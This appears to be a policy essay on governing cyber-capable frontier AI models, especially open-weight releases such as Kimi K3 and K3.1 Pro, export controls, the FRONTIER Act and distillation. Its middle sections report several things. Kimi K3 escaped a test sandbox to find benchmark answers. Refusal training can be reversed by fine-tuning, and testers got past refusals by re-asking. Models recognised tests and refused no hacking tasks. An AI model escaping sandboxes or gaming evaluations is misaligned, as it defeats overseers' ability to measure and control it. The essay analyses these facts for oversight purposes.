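People who neither train models nor belong to a partner programme still bear the risk if a review fails, but they have no part in the voluntary system and cannot read its framework. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, warns in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that "we wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, or if governments were using them.

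Vendors and export officials don't have to consult the public. Ordinary people have more influence over a law, since they can vote, write to Congress and usually comment on an agency's draft rules. In September, for example, consumer groups asked the Senate for binding standards.

An SRO's governors would be independent of the industry, but they would not necessarily represent the public. Hassabis suggested Turing Award winners, who would understand the tests but might know little about running a rural clinic. Scott Bessent's plan would have given Wall Street firms a say in the standards. The reported plan did not mention seats for hospitals or water companies, which, like banks, have good reason to worry about cyberattacks.

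Exploits and test questions have to stay secret, but the White House could already publish the number of models reviewed, the length of each review, the criteria for partners and the names of the people who approved the rules. This information would be of very little use to an attacker.

Congress could also reserve board or advisory seats for nominees of hospitals, utilities and consumer groups, and give a few of these nominees security clearances. They would need a budget for their own technical advisers, or they would have to ask the laboratories' engineers to explain the tests the laboratories had to pass.

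## Whether any gate survives the release of open weights

A partner list, a licence or a nationality check keeps people away from a model only while somebody controls the servers it runs on. Once a developer has published the weights, it can post a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. A court in one country can order a website to take the weights down, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already made in other countries.

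A developer's refusal training doesn't last either, because a user can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. The institute's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again until it agreed.

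Faults found after publication are just as hard to correct. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had published the weights in July, so it could warn users or train a successor but could not change the copies they already had.

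### How far behind the open models are

Releasing a model's weights irreversibly matters less if the model is too weak to be dangerous, so UK AISI tracks how far open models trail closed ones. It finds a closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their release dates. As of July, the strongest open model it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

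UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that gets stuck halfway may also lack the ability to carry out a long plan rather than the hacking skill for the next step. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other estimates vary with what the researchers measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months in October, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI and DeepSeek used different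 tests, and DeepSeek had an interest in the smaller number.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". Closed models became much better at hacking in 2026, so the models anyone can download did too.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. This was close to a government review of an open model before its weights were released, but neither institute could have delayed the release.

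In ExploitBench, one of their tests, a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

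Moonshot published the weights anyway, then trained the model much further and launched the result, K3.1 Pro, on October 23. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that K3.1 Pro's weights were on Hugging Face.

Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking skill rose steadily during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, and removed both for the open release. To measure the effect, Moonshot used a test that gives a model the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint, and asks it to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the original K3 solved 33.3%.

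The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. Someone could also try to train the missing skill back in, since security exercises are easy to find. Still, few developers publish a comparison of results with and without a safety measure, and a regulator could reasonably ask other developers to publish one.

UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger defences and found it about as good at attacking them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for approved users. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model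 is better. Neither could break into the institute's hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had done so.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could get into a well-defended company, though many small organisations also have nobody watching their networks at night.

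Western companies publish weights too. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). A coding score is weak evidence about hacking, since K3.1 Pro's two versions differed in hacking skill even though Moonshot had kept the general coding exercises for both. Unlike Kimi, Large 4 and Ergo come from developers that European and American authorities can reach before publication.

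### A head start with an end date

Restricting a closed model can still give defenders time. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model and gives it to government testers for 30 days. Trusted partners then have it to themselves for two months before the public gets a version with safeguards. Six months after the laboratory finished its model, a developer in another country releases an equally capable open one. The American review doesn't delay that release. The table also shows what happens with a lag of four or seven months, counting each month as 30 days.

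| Who gets the model | Day | Days left with a 4-month lag | Days left with a 6-month lag | Days left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | 0 | 120 | 180 | 210 |
| Trusted partners | 30 | 90 | 150 | 180 |
| The public, with safeguards | 90 | 30 | 90 | 120 |

With a six-month lag, the partners have 150 days to prepare and everyone else has 90. With a four-month lag, a hospital outside the partner list has only one month. Each week that only testers have the model also shortens the partners' preparation by a week, which is a good reason to let some defenders start work during testing.

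The actual dates were close to those in the middle column. Anthropic's partners got Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot's weights were available by November 5, 149 days later. The export controls cut off the partners' access to Mythos 5 for 14 of those days, but there is no sign that the controls slowed Moonshot.

For software that depends on volunteers, 150 days is probably not enough. According to Anthropic's counts for the 164 days from May 22 to November 2, maintainers of open-source programs patched another 532 reported flaws, while the number they knew about and had not patched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. But organisations can also use the time for precautions that work against undiscovered flaws, such as keeping backups offline and separating important systems from the rest of the network.

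Defenders will have to repeat this with each generation of models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's closed frontier models to reach open ones in 2027, according to Martin. A thief could end a head start much sooner by stealing a closed model's weights. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but reporting it would not get the weights back.

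### Who could stop a publication

A government can target a developer in its own country, a developer abroad, or the companies that host the weights or sell access to a copy. The five arrangements differ widely in how far they reach each of these. The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act for mandatory review and Mark Thomas's design for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

| Arrangement | Domestic developer, before it publishes | Foreign developer | Companies that host the model |
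|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Only if it agrees | Only if it agrees | No |
| Mandatory review | Yes, but officials may learn of the release too late | On paper, if it does business in the United States | Not for simply running a copy |
| Vendor-controlled access | Only by its own choice | Only by its own choice | Each controls only its own service |
| Export controls | Doubtful, since published technology is exempt | Mainly through its supply of chips | Mainly through their supply of chips |
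| SRO | Yes | Only through companies in the United States | Yes, through a registry |

**Voluntary testing.** The White House's August framework excludes open models, although testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterward. The exclusion makes some sense if officials fear that a review would discourage American companies from competing with Moonshot, though a company could decline a voluntary review. CAISI can still test open models outside the framework, as it did with K3, and warn defenders about what it finds.

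The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" to include giving others a model for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes weights is deploying the model and has to report on it. But the developer publishes its report when it deploys, and by then people may already be downloading the weights. An emergency order to suspend the model would have to come before the weights are published, based on a licensed assessor's warning or the quarterly reports on internal use. With a closed model, an order that arrives a day late still cuts off nearly all later use. Congress could fix the timing problem for open weights by requiring developers to give notice, perhaps 30 days, before they publish the weights of a covered model.

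The bill puts its duties on whoever trained the model. A cloud company that only runs K3.1 Pro for customers would therefore have no reports to write. But when a developer adjusts an existing model, the bill also counts the computing power used in the original training, so a start-up that retrained an open model for a weekend might count as a frontier developer, with duties for a model it mostly did not make. The U.S. House of Representatives would need to settle this before passing the bill, or the bill could cover many small companies by accident.

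The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Mistral would have to evaluate Large 4 and reduce its risks if the model exceeded the Act's computing threshold. The European Commission could later order Mistral to withdraw the model, but this would do little about existing copies.

A vendor gives up control over access to a model when it publishes the weights. It can still attach licence conditions. The newsletter *Data Points* reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* that Moonshot released K3 under a restrictive licence. A licence lets Moonshot sue a business that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal.

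American export regulations do not cover "published" technology or software, meaning anything that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on an open website qualifies. Older guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also exempted technology that became public through the transfer itself. On an ordinary reading, an American developer therefore needs no licence to publish its weights, and a foreigner needs none to download them. In June, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5, but it could probably have published the model's weights for anyone to download without one.

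BIS could narrow the exemption. In 2020 it kept control over certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone had posted them online, and it could write a similar rule for dangerous weights. A developer would probably challenge such a rule under the First Amendment, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. The government could answer that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. Even if the rule survived, it would do little about weights that a foreign company trained and published abroad.

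The government can also try to stop a foreign developer from getting chips. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If this is true, the chip controls did not prevent Moonshot from training one of the strongest open models, though they might have made the work slower or more expensive.

Under his proposal for self-regulation, Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and put open-source representatives on the standards body's board. Even once passing became compulsory for the American market, Moonshot could ignore the rule and publish its weights anyway, so the rule would mainly constrain companies that wanted to sell the model or build it into their products.

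The proposal could also miss dangerous open models. Hassabis wants the benchmarks that define a frontier model to keep pace with AI's abilities, and would exempt models below that threshold. If the threshold rises as fast as the best closed models improve, an open model six months behind might never reach it, even if it is very good at hacking. K3.1 Pro reached the level of June's Mythos 5 in the autumn, when the frontier had already advanced. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger would cover K3.1 Pro, and the standards body could raise that threshold once defenders had dealt with the danger.

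Thomas puts the burden on companies inside the United States. The supervising agency would keep a registry of open models that had passed publicly funded tests. Only registered models could be deployed, and a company deploying one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or add dangerous skills. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a closed foreign model only if the SRO had certified that their American version followed its rules.

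Thomas accepts that a determined individual would get round this, but argues that businesses account for most use of the models and much of the risk. That is right for accidents, such as a bank connecting a careless agent to its payment system, but a gang that wants to attack the bank will not consult a registry before choosing a model. Hosts could still make attacks harder because large models need expensive machines. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least eight advanced chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece. Many attackers would have to rent such hardware, and a registry would give American cloud companies a reason to ask what they were running on it. The more capable groups could rent abroad or use a stolen account.

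Only the Chinese government could easily stop Moonshot from publishing a model's weights. But the assessment it requires for public chatbots mostly covers their output, and national policy favours openness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and the Beijing Municipal Government advertised K3's coming release in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

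China has reasons to reconsider, since criminals can use Moonshot's model to attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. Thomas's long-term answer, taken from Google's white paper, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Testing would then happen in the country that can still prevent publication. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust each other's testers, at a time when the White House has been reluctant to let even British testers go first.

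### Learning from a closed model's answers

A developer can also get some of a closed model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The new model has different weights but may pick up much of the original's ability.

The answers can be cheap. Suppose a laboratory wants a million of them, each 2,000 tokens long. At Anthropic's price of $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, the two billion tokens would cost $250,000, and at Fable 5's price less than half of that. If the laboratory spread the work over 10,000 accounts, it would ask only 100 questions from each. A vendor would struggle to tell any one of these accounts from an ordinary customer's, which is why Anthropic looks for patterns across its stored traffic.

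Distillation works, and companies openly use it to make small versions of their own models. It is much harder to establish whether a particular rival depends on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model was also behind in mathematics.

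This would fit with Anthropic's filters, which pass risky security questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. A laboratory copying Fable 5's answers would therefore learn more about programming than about hacking. But a company that trained on little security material would end up with the same pattern, so K3's scores aren't enough to tell whether it was trained on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's later improvement to its own reinforcement learning. If so, better protection against distillation would at most have slowed the company down.

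A restricted preview makes distillation harder, because a developer can't buy answers from a model that only 50 organisations may use. The protection weakens when the model goes on general sale. Vendors also can't count on public sympathy, because American supporters of open weights increasingly see distillation as legitimate, according to The Decoder.

### The case for open weights

The first good argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can check the model for themselves. When UK AISI and CAISI examined K3 before publication, Moonshot's hosting limited them to selected tests. After the weights came out, the security company Irregular ran K3 on its own system and put it through three sets of tests, from short exercises to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was particularly good at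 turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Anzen Research audited K3's behaviour and published all its logs and settings so that anyone could repeat the work. It found that K3 almost always recognised a test, and that some apparent refusals came from the hosting company's filters, though a customer could easily mistake them for the model's own. By contrast, readers of METR's published review have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed from it. UK AISI also needs open weights for some of its safety research.

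Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial filters blocked its investigation of a break-in. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights during an emergency, so security tools built on them would have kept working through the June shutdown of Fable 5. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Open models can also cost less. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a price at which a small charity could afford to scan all its software.

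Competition may be the argument for open weights that most customers notice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that K3.1 Pro costs half as much on Moonshot's service as Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Without such rivals, the few companies that decide through partner programmes who gets the strongest tools could also charge what they liked for them.

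The danger remains despite these benefits, but they affect how much danger a release must add before a government should stop it. The government should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose existing models would let 30 of 100 criminal groups break into a hospital, and a new open model would raise this to 33. The release would cause three more break-ins, but if defenders used the same model to prevent five, it would do more good than harm.

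Moonshot's figures give this argument some support. On its exploit test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than K3.1 Pro's 81%, so a criminal who wanted help writing exploits could use DeepSeek's model and gain little from Moonshot's. The argument is weaker for carrying out whole attacks. UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level at this on its new networks, so its release did add to what attackers could do with open models.

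Comparing each open release with the previous one can also let small, individually defensible increases in danger add up to a very dangerous model. Moonshot's principle is that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit goes further than what most open developers have promised, but it rises whenever a closed laboratory releases a stronger model, whether or not defenders are ready.

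The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether help already available from an open model counts as public. It treats help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that anything K3.1 Pro already provides is public. But the bill's separate exemption for public information applies only to sources other than AI models, which suggests that its drafters did not want one model's release to excuse the next. Unless Congress clarifies this, an official with 30 days to judge a new open model would not know whether to compare it only with sources other than AI models or also with the open models already released.
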